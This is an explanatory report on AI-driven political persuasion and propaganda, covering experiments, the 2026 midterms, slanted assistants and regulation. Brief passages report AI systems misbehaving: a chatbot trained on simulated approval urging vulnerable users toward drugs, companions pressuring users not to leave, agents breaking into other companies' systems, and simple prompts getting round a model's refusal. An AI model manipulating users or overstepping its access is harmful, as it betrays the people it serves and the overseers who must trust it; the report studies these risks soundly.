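Huang's experiments mean that researchers who measure only attitudes could misjudge a campaign. They might record crude slogans as a failure because people liked the government less, even though fewer people would have joined a protest. The experiments also suggest that a government that depends on fear has less goodwill to rely on if it starts to look weak.

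### Facial recognition and unrest

Surveillance can prevent protest without propaganda. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how Chinese police forces used facial recognition, which matches faces on camera to names in a database. They combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

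Researchers found that police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Protests often die down anyway, so a fall in unrest after the purchases would not prove that the technology caused it. The researchers therefore compared how different places responded to good weather, when people are more likely to protest. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

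Cameras and the arrest of organisers can both reduce protest, even if nobody likes the government. Cameras let the police identify people afterwards, which makes everyone more cautious. In Kuran's town, a resident who would have joined two other protesters might now wait for five.

The study can't separate these two explanations. Its records of unrest come from news reports, so part of the decline could reflect less reporting. Police also bought high-resolution cameras, which may have helped even without facial recognition software. According to SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, the purchases also stimulated innovation in products for government and commercial customers. Each wave of unrest may therefore have led to better police tools for dealing with the next.

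### China's social credit system

Cameras mostly deter people from doing things, while rewards could also encourage them to do what a government wants. China's social credit system is the standard example of a state that trains its people in this way. The country has no single national score, although popular accounts describe a computer that watches every citizen and adjusts a score that decides whether they can travel or borrow money.

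China's cabinet published a plan for the social credit system in 2014. The system brings together several largely unrelated programmes, and people often confuse them with a commercial rating called Sesame Credit.

| Programme | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Financial credit records | The central bank | Records loans and repayments |
| Company records | Regulators | Track whether firms follow rules on matters such as tax and food safety |
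| Court blacklist | Courts | Bars people who ignore court judgments, such as orders to repay a debt, from flights and high-speed trains |
| Local points schemes | Some cities | Add or deduct points for everyday conduct |
| Sesame Credit | Ant Group, a private company | Rates customers and waives deposits for those with high scores |

The local schemes come closest to conditioning. In Rongcheng, a city on the east coast, residents began with 1,000 points. They could gain points by volunteering and lose them for offences such as dangerous driving, and a high total brought small benefits such as cheaper heating. This is a weak schedule of reinforcement, because someone who spends a Saturday picking up litter might not get a discount until months later. A joke posted online may get its first like within seconds.

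The blacklist has more force. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy high-speed train tickets. The government said that about 3.5 million people and companies had settled their debts, taxes or fines under this pressure. Some would have paid anyway, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many. Even if the blacklist caused every payment, that would show that people pay debts to regain the right to fly, not that the blacklist trained them to be loyal.

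There is little reliable evidence on how the local schemes affect behaviour. For *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019), Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users, and only about 7% said they were part of a local government scheme. A score can't influence the behaviour of someone who doesn't know it exists. About 80% approved of social credit systems in general, although some may have thought it unwise to express disapproval.

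That approval may also depend on what people know about the system. Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao reported in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022) that Chinese students supported social credit less after learning how the government could use it for repression. A government that controls the media can therefore help maintain support for its other means of control by hiding their repressive uses.

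### AI-written propaganda

AI's clearest contribution to propaganda so far is making it cheaper to write. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's operation during the 2016 American election, which was run without AI, employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week, or two or three each. The operation's effect on voters is still disputed.

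In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a machine could replace the people who write propaganda. They had GPT-3 write its own versions of six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Of those who read nothing, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

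GPT-3 did better when a person improved its instructions or threw out its weaker articles, and in some conditions it matched the originals. It is also much older and weaker than current models. But participants answered immediately after reading an article about a subject that many had probably never considered, and nobody had argued the other side.

DCWeekly.org looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian propaganda network that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson, examined the effects of AI outside the laboratory by comparing the site's articles from before and after its operators began using it. Across nearly 23,000 articles, the researchers found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site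 also covered a wider range of subjects after the change.

To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed people articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. The later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators were publishing twice as many, but that doesn't necessarily mean they reached twice as many readers.

Chinese operators have also used AI to invent public reactions. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a campaign, discovered by OpenAI, against a Taiwanese game in which players try to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. The operators had ChatGPT write comments criticising the game, then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. This kind of propaganda targets people's beliefs about what others think. In Kuran's town, for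 example, a hundred fake supporters of the mayor could keep the real residents at home.

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a more ambitious plan. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained nearly 400 pages of them and published their findings in August 2025. According to the documents, the company had developed a system that collects social media posts, profiles individuals and writes messages for lifelike fake accounts to send them. The company had gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and had targeted audiences in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied running such operations.

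The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do than of what it achieved. Cambridge Analytica made similar claims, and investigators later doubted them. The system would also depend on personalisation, which adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in experiments. Fake accounts that hold convincing conversations could be more useful, because they might get the attention that most propaganda doesn't.

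Such services no longer require the resources of a state. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI had cut costs enough for many more firms to offer them (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

### State media in the training data

A government may also influence foreign chatbots without running any accounts, because its state media can supply much of the training text in a language. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the answers people receive.

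*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* first put political questions to LLMs in many languages. Answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom were more favourable to those countries' governments. The paper acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Perhaps people in some of those countries like their governments more and write about them more favourably.

They therefore looked at China in more detail, and found text that the state had scripted or coordinated in a large collection used to train LLMs. When they gave a freely downloadable model extra training on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial chatbots also gave more positive answers about these leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The extra training shows that state media can have this effect, but the difference between languages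 could also reflect self-censorship by ordinary Chinese writers.

The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the problem persists. Newer models can complete more phrases from state media than the older ones could, which suggests that they have memorised more of it.

Propagandists could try to exploit this by flooding the web with articles meant for machines. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a Russian network called Pravda about a third of the time when asked about them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate, about 5%, and saw that chatbots mostly cited the network when there was little reliable coverage of the subject. If so, the network can influence answers about an obscure rumour more easily than answers about the war in Ukraine.

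No one has measured how much these slants change readers' opinions, but the small effect in Kalla's trial suggests the change may be small. Still, chatbots could help governments with a problem Chen and Yang identified, that people rarely seek out political information. A student who would never open a state newspaper may ask a chatbot to explain a protest for her homework, and the answer may draw on that newspaper without naming it. A chatbot that had learned from a free press could instead give her information her government censors, so authoritarian governments have a reason to control which chatbots their citizens can use.

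## From the effect on one person to the effect on a population

Few persuaders control a country's schools and broadcasters. A political campaign or a company has to find its own audience, and how many people it finds can matter more than how well it persuades them. A simple formula connects the two:

population shift = (share reached × share who engage × effect × retention) − effect of rivals

The population shift is the average change in opinion across everyone, including people the persuader never reached. The effect is the average change among people who engage with the message. Retention is the share of that change that remains when it matters, such as on polling day.

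Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. One post may reach ten thousand times as many people as another, but it is very unlikely to be ten thousand times as persuasive. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how a message affects each person who sees it.

### Campaign texts and a slanted assistant

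CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how some candidates used AI agents to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The agent sends each voter an opening message and answers any replies using the campaign's speeches, press releases and website. One supplier, Convos.ai, then scores the voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), so staff know whom to contact again.

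Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. About 1.2% of the texts therefore started one. In Kalla's trial, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. If every text conversation did the same, the average shift among the recipients would be:

35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 × 21 = 0.25 points

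A slanted assistant could shift a population's average opinion more than the texts, even with a much weaker effect on each person. Kalla's stealth chatbot moved opinion by 1 point over eight weeks. If a whole population used one like it, the average would shift by 1 point, four times as much as with the texts. If only a quarter of people used it, the two methods would shift the average equally. The 1 point already accounts for differences in engagement, because it is an average over everyone who had the chatbot, including people who never mentioned the economy to it.

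Both effects come from one trial of one policy, and the trial could not rule out a stealth effect of zero. The number of texts may also overstate the number of people reached, since a firm may text the same voter several times. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result for the texts.

| Assumption | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Each text goes to a different person, and each conversation has the full effect | 0.25 |
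| Each person receives three texts | 0.74 |
| Knowing that the agent wants to persuade them halves the effect on voters | 0.12 |
| Only 40% of the effect remains on polling day | 0.10 |

The third row draws on *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. People who knew its purpose argued back more and found the chatbot colder. Kalla's conversation was openly persuasive, so the 21 points may already reflect some of this loss. Vector's agents did not try to persuade everyone, because campaigns sometimes only wanted to hear what voters cared about.

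Other campaigns besides Vector have had low engagement. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with his agent. Chen and colleagues tested a paid Facebook advertisement that drew in under 1% of the people who saw it. Phone calls did worse. In 2024, an Ohio candidate's AI caller rang almost 1,000 voters in five minutes, and nearly all of them hung up within seconds, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*.

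Few people reply to texts, but Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. He also said that Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, deep canvassing persuaded people less than a basic instruction did. The firm may therefore be giving up some persuasion to keep people talking.

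### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot and $100 for each one persuaded by video advertisements. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person. Simon, citing the published version of their paper, gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75.

Campaign professionals put the cost of advertisements at $50 per 1,000 showings, or 5 cents each. In the experiment, a persuasive video had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks, but participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive in ordinary viewing. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points. Dividing 5 cents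 by 0.0005 gives a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

They made no such reduction for chatbots. A conversation cost $2.39 through Prolific, $2.64 through a Meta advertisement that offered people a dollar, and $3.68 through one that offered no payment. Dividing each cost by the full 5 points (0.05) gives $48, $53 and $74.

The chatbot's advantage depends on this difference in treatment. With the median expert's figure of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues chose 1% because campaigns often have minimal effects in the field and experts tend to overestimate them. People who choose to talk to a chatbot are paying some attention, so a smaller reduction makes sense. But if chatbots lost even half their effect outside the experiment, their cost would double to between $96 and $148, and most of the advantage would disappear. The researchers saw signs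 of such a loss in the transcripts, where people from Prolific seemed easier to persuade or more willing to engage than people from Meta.

A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who newly supports cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Changing that person's vote would probably cost more.

A campaign also cannot keep buying conversations at the lowest price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. YouTube estimates that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 supporters even with the 1% assumption.

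Nearly all of the chatbot's cost is for finding people to talk to. Running the model costs about 5 cents per conversation, so a cheaper model would save a campaign almost nothing. A company whose users already open its chatbot every day would pay only the running cost, which comes to about $1 per persuaded voter on the same assumptions. It would still need users to agree to a political conversation, or rely on the much weaker stealth method.

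### Repeated influence

A feed or an assistant reaches the same people again and again, so small effects might add up. How far they add up depends on how quickly each one fades. Let d be the shift that each month's exposure produces, and r the share of the existing shift that survives until the next month. The total stops growing when each month's gain only replaces what has faded:

total = r × total + d, so total = d ÷ (1 − r)

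If each monthly dose shifts opinion by 1 point and 40% of the total shift carries over to the next month, the total is 1 point after the first dose, 1.4 after the second and 1.56 after the third. It levels off at 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 points, even if the doses continue for years. Holding a population 10 points away from its usual opinion would take a dose of 6 points every month.

Kalla's 1 point was the total after eight weeks, so it should not go into this formula as a monthly dose. If two monthly doses produced it, each was about 0.7 points, and the total would level off at 1.2 points.

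The formula assumes that the same share of an effect fades every month. But Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14% of the effect after a median of ten months, which suggests that most of an effect fades early and a small part lasts. At a constant rate, 82% of the effect would have to remain from each month to the next to leave that much after ten months, about twice the share that the earlier study measured after one month.

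Repetition would have a larger effect if part of each dose lasted. If 40% of each 1-point dose remained after one month and 14% never faded, monthly doses would add up to 2.9 points after one year and 9.6 after five, and the total would keep rising by 0.14 points a month. The follow-up is too imprecise to support any one forecast. Its interval allows a lasting part of 3% to about 25%, which would give between 3 and 16 points after five years.

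These totals also assume that the sixtieth exposure works as well as the first, and there is some evidence that it wouldn't. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) review earlier experiments on partisan news. In one, a second exposure moved people further but by less than the first, while other research found that repetition added nothing. Repetition can also backfire with some people. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those inclined to distrust scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring to read and became less likely to support climate action, while those inclined to trust it became more likely to.

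Baum and colleagues tried to measure whether the effects of repeated messages add up. They gave Americans an article for or against legalising marijuana in one or both of two surveys a week apart, starting with 7,393 people. They found signs that the effect of a single article could last a week, but concluded that testing whether a second article added to it would take an unrealistic number of participants. A second message usually adds less than the first, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. People also drop out, and only 61% of the original participants completed the study's third survey. Nobody has yet measured how the effects of AI persuasion build up over years.

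### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their supporters spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated ads before the midterms, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. It identified close to 300 such ads, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

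In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers released an advertisement showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, plotting inside a Trojan horse labelled "definitely not communism". In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of James Talarico drawing on a Bible with a crayon. El-Sayed and Talarico both won, and Democrats did very well across the country.

Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the advertisements may have failed because they were often absurd. A programmer in Dallas remembered nothing about one except thinking it was "so clearly fake". Campaigns may correct this, and a Republican strategist expects AI advertisements to look as good as any others by 2028.

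Foreign governments also seem to have had little success. CNA reports that, according to the network analysis firm Graphika, three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger targeted American, Israeli and French voters at the same time. It used more than 50 fake accounts, published over 150,000 posts on X and promoted them with more than 1,000 automated accounts. An Iranian campaign published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations with the United States rather than the midterms. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, cautioned that other operations may not have come to light.

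*'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) quotes experts who reached similar conclusions about the previous national election, the 2024 presidential race. They thought that AI had not decided it and that older methods of misleading voters had been enough.

However, the midterms are a poor test of persuasive chatbots. Most of the AI spending that researchers tracked went on video advertisements, which could not respond to voters' objections. Text conversations were closer to the experiments, but even a firm as active as Vector held only about 35,000.

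### Why an election result cannot settle the question

An election produces one result, and nobody can see what would have happened without the advertisements. If advertisements cut a party's losing margin from 8 points to 7, they worked, even though the party still lost. Republicans were also campaigning amid widespread discontent in 2026, which could have hidden a real gain from the advertisements.

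Comparing places with many AI advertisements to places with few doesn't measure the advertisements' effect on votes, because campaigns and their opponents both spend most where they expect a close race. A heavily advertised district would have a closer result than a safe one even if the advertisements changed no votes.

A campaign could get a better answer by withholding its messages from a random group of voters and surveying everyone afterwards. But a simple comparison needs roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, assuming about half of voters support the candidate. Detecting a 0.25-point difference takes about 630,000 in each group. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is too small to detect either effect reliably.

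### The dispute over missing effects

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli takes the lack of visible effects as evidence that AI persuasion does little outside experiments. The 2026 figures support Simon, because only one or two in every hundred texts started a conversation. They also fit Tadepalli's argument, but that argument only counts against effects large enough to see, such as a 10-point shift towards one party.

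A shift of less than a point can still decide a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, so fewer than 6,000 people switching sides would have reversed the result. That is about 0.12% of voters, half the 0.25-point shift calculated for the texts. But that shift was in opinions of an economic policy, and opinions of presidential candidates are harder to move. CBS News reports that in the 2024 American experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots discussing policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. Many other things, including the weather, can also change 0.12% of votes, and a campaign can't know months in advance which state will be that close.

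Hidden influence could also explain why nobody has noticed an effect. Covert operators have no reason to announce a success, and a subtle slant in an assistant's answers is hard to detect. But in Kalla's trial, the hidden method had about a twentieth of the open method's effect. Operators who keep their persuasion subtle to avoid notice may therefore have only a small effect.

Some influence may be hard to see because nobody intends it. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reports that AI tools for polishing social media posts shifted the posts' positions, even when told not to. A small change to each post could affect many readers if millions of people use the same tool. Readers see an ordinary post from someone they follow and have no reason to suspect that AI changed it.

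Deepfakes may also do damage that doesn't show up in election results. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, partly because fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as invented.

### Competing persuaders and a single supplier

The last term in the formula, the effect of rivals, depends on who else can persuade the same people. If two parties text the same voters with equally good agents, the effects cancel out on average, and neither party gains from the money it spent. If only one party has such an agent, it keeps the whole gain.

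Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not make such contests fair by itself, because the companies that build the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models argue for. If a company let its model argue for a tax cut but not against one, supporters of the tax would have to rely on a weaker model or on people. The researchers also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

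Assistants that people use every day raise the same problem on a larger scale. The table assumes that each person uses one assistant and that each slanted assistant moves its users by 1 point.

| Assistants in use | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| One, slanted to the left | 1 to the left |
| Two of equal size, slanted in opposite directions | 0 |
| Two slanted in opposite directions, with 70% of people using the left-leaning one | 0.4 to the left |
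| Two of equal size, both slanted to the left | 1 to the left |

Competition therefore protects the average only if the assistants differ. At least two did in 2026, when the research studio Convovo asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The models answered through the companies' developer interfaces and were told not to hedge. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to choose when asked the same question directly, though Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that simple prompts could get round this. Having more suppliers doesn't guarantee variety, since the Centre for Policy Studies found that 23 of 24 AI platforms leaned left on most public policy questions.

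*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the CITP Blog of Princeton University's technology policy centre, describes a study in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts, with memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards each user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. If similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans use ChatGPT, this slant might push the two sides apart by making each a little surer of its views, while leaving average opinion unchanged. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they measured the answers, not whether anyone changed their mind.

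A single supplier would avoid most of the obstacles that campaigns face, and no other assistant would contradict it. Unless a government also controlled the media, people would still hear other views from the press, politicians and friends. They could also stop using the assistant if they noticed the slant.

No chatbot has that kind of reach over political information yet. Surveys cited by CITP Blog found that between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. But 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI-generated summaries in search results. A search company that slanted its summaries could therefore reach many people who have never asked a chatbot about politics.

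## Laws, company policies and technical measures against manipulation

Governments and companies have tried to limit AI influence by restricting whom a persuader can reach, making apps easier to leave, and telling people when they are dealing with AI. Researchers have tested few of these measures. Labelling text as AI-written is one of the most popular, but in the main experiment on it, the label did not make the text less persuasive.

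### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, so it targets the moment when a persuader changes someone's mind or behaviour. According to guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces parts of the Act, a practice must meet all four of the ban's conditions to be prohibited. The table applies them to an invented case in which a company secretly slants its popular assistant against a new road toll.

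| Condition | What it covers | The slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use | Developers and the organisations that use their systems | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Stimuli too brief to notice, exploiting psychological weaknesses, false or misleading information | Probably met if it makes false claims, less clear if it only selects true ones |
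| The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect | Seriously weakening people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Doubtful if it moves opinion by only a point |
| The changed behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Mainly physical, psychological, financial or economic harm | Probably not met |

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

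Under *Recital 29*, the official explanation of the ban, a system can break the ban even if nobody intended the harm, and the harm may build up over time. The guidelines add that a system can break the ban by learning to manipulate during training, for example by exploiting human feedback. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated approval, and it encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs. It could therefore fall under the ban if a company released it without proper safeguards.

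The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI does not cover ordinary persuasion. In its guidelines, the Commission treats influence as lawful persuasion when it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge for themselves. Advertising is not inherently manipulative, even when AI personalises it. A companion app may use human-like warmth to keep people engaged, as long as this is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The Commission says the Act's bans should be interpreted narrowly, because breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and brings the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

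The harm condition excludes much political influence. Someone who changes his mind about a toll after reading slanted answers has not obviously suffered physical, psychological or financial harm. Regulators could take a broader view, since the guidelines say that significant harm to individuals may combine with harm to society, and list elections among the settings where a chatbot's errors can have serious consequences.

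Another ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is AI that uses addictive reinforcement schedules to keep young users dependent. This ban also applies only where there is significant harm.

Both bans apply to free, open-source models. But a regulator has to find the person responsible, which is much harder when an anonymous operator runs a downloaded model from another continent than when a company sells a chatbot in Europe.

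### Enforcement in Europe

The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anyone can now complain to the AI Office, though not anonymously. A separate channel lets employees and contractors report their companies anonymously. This could help expose hidden slants in chatbots, because staff can see secret instructions that users can't.

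The first cases under the EU AI Act, reported in mid-October, concerned hacking (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such break-ins. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies. The Act's ban on manipulation had not yet faced a similar test.

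Older laws have already produced penalties. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million data protection fine for Replika in Italy and a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, all within 14 months. None of these legal routes requires proof of manipulation as the AI Act defines it. The European Commission points out that EU consumer law, unlike the AI Act, sets no threshold of significant harm.

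### Feeds without profiling and limits on political advertising

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour). Users can then choose a feed that isn't based on what they clicked before.

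A platform can undermine users' right to a feed that isn't based on profiling by making the option hard to find. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier and to save it.

Even a clearly visible option to switch feeds may change little. X already let users switch, yet about three-quarters of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the ranked feed when they joined it. Turning a ranked feed off seems to have little effect on attitudes once people follow the accounts it promoted.

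A feed without profiling can still be slanted. If a platform's owner promotes every post against the toll by the same amount for everyone, the ranking uses no personal data and complies with Article 38. The Digital Services Act might still cover this through its requirement that the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems pose to society.

Another way to give users control is to let them choose who ranks the posts they see. The social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to feeds published by outside developers. This weakens the owner's control over what people see, but it also lets users pick a feed that shows only their own side. Even rankings designed to reduce hostility had only a small effect when Stray and colleagues tested them, and the people who choose such a feed may be those who need it least.

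European rules on political advertising restrict reach more directly. According to the Commission's guidelines, advertisers may target online political advertisements only with data that people have provided themselves, and only with their explicit consent. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU in 2025. Tailoring messages makes them only slightly more persuasive, so the withdrawal of paid advertising probably matters more than the limits on personal data. Parties can still publish ordinary posts, and a platform's owner can reach users without buying advertisements.

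### Companion chatbots in China and California

Rules on companion chatbots mainly target attachment and excessive use. China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency among the risks that prompted them. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the rules cover services that imitate a person's personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots and question-and-answer tools are exempt.

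Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reports that companies must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over their data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 19 also requires a convenient way to leave.

That last duty addresses the emotional pressure some AI companions use when people say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that this pressure can keep people chatting a little longer. Whether the rule stops it depends on how officials interpret the rule, since an app could provide a large exit button and still have the companion plead with users to stay.

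The exemptions also leave gaps. A person can become attached to a general-purpose assistant, as many users of GPT-4o did, and whether a product is a question-and-answer tool or a companion may depend on how someone uses it. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the December 2025 draft left out products aimed at users abroad.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) relies more on private lawsuits. People harmed by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Companies must have safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind minors, every three hours of continuous use, that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. Most of the requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reports begin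 in July 2027, according to another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims.

A reminder after three hours will reach only the heaviest users. Adults in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues averaged about five minutes a day on ChatGPT. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening could become dependent on it without seeing the reminder.

Earlier drafts of the bill contained two requirements that are not in the final law. One draft would have required regular independent audits and a public summary of the results, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Early versions would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a schedule that makes behaviour slow to die out.

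### What AI companies have promised

In its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks from its models, OpenAI graded each model from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released that April, tracks only three areas, and persuasion is not one of them.

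OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion does not fit the last test well, because most of its effect fades within months. OpenAI also argued that it already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views and had built in safeguards, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* by the blogger thezvi.

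The blogger objected that persuasion had disappeared even from the list of risks OpenAI would study. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Removing persuasion from the framework matters in practice because a prohibition on misuse doesn't commit the company to measuring how persuasive each new model is before release.

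Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction by adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model would reach this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

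Google DeepMind (2026) then described how it tests for this with human participants. Researchers record people's attitudes and randomly assign them to material without AI, a chatbot explicitly instructed to steer them, or a chatbot given no explicit instruction to do so. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe what people do. They measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how well those techniques work. This helps because a model might flatter people constantly to no effect, or mislead them rarely but successfully.

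DeepMind calls its capability level for manipulation exploratory. The level was still in version 3.1 of the company's framework, published in April 2026, and was listed under misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. Misuse usually means that an outsider exploits the model, so a policy written for it offers less protection against a company that deliberately slants its own product.

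Companies also restrict how customers use their models. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage rules prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had narrowed its rules a month earlier to ban deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Companies can use such rules to deny campaigns access to the best models, and can expose covert operators by monitoring accounts, as happened with the Chinese campaign against a Taiwanese game. But anyone can download a model and use it without following these rules. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by adding a reward model.

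European law requires makers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation, and regulators have been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. So OpenAI has to address this risk in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

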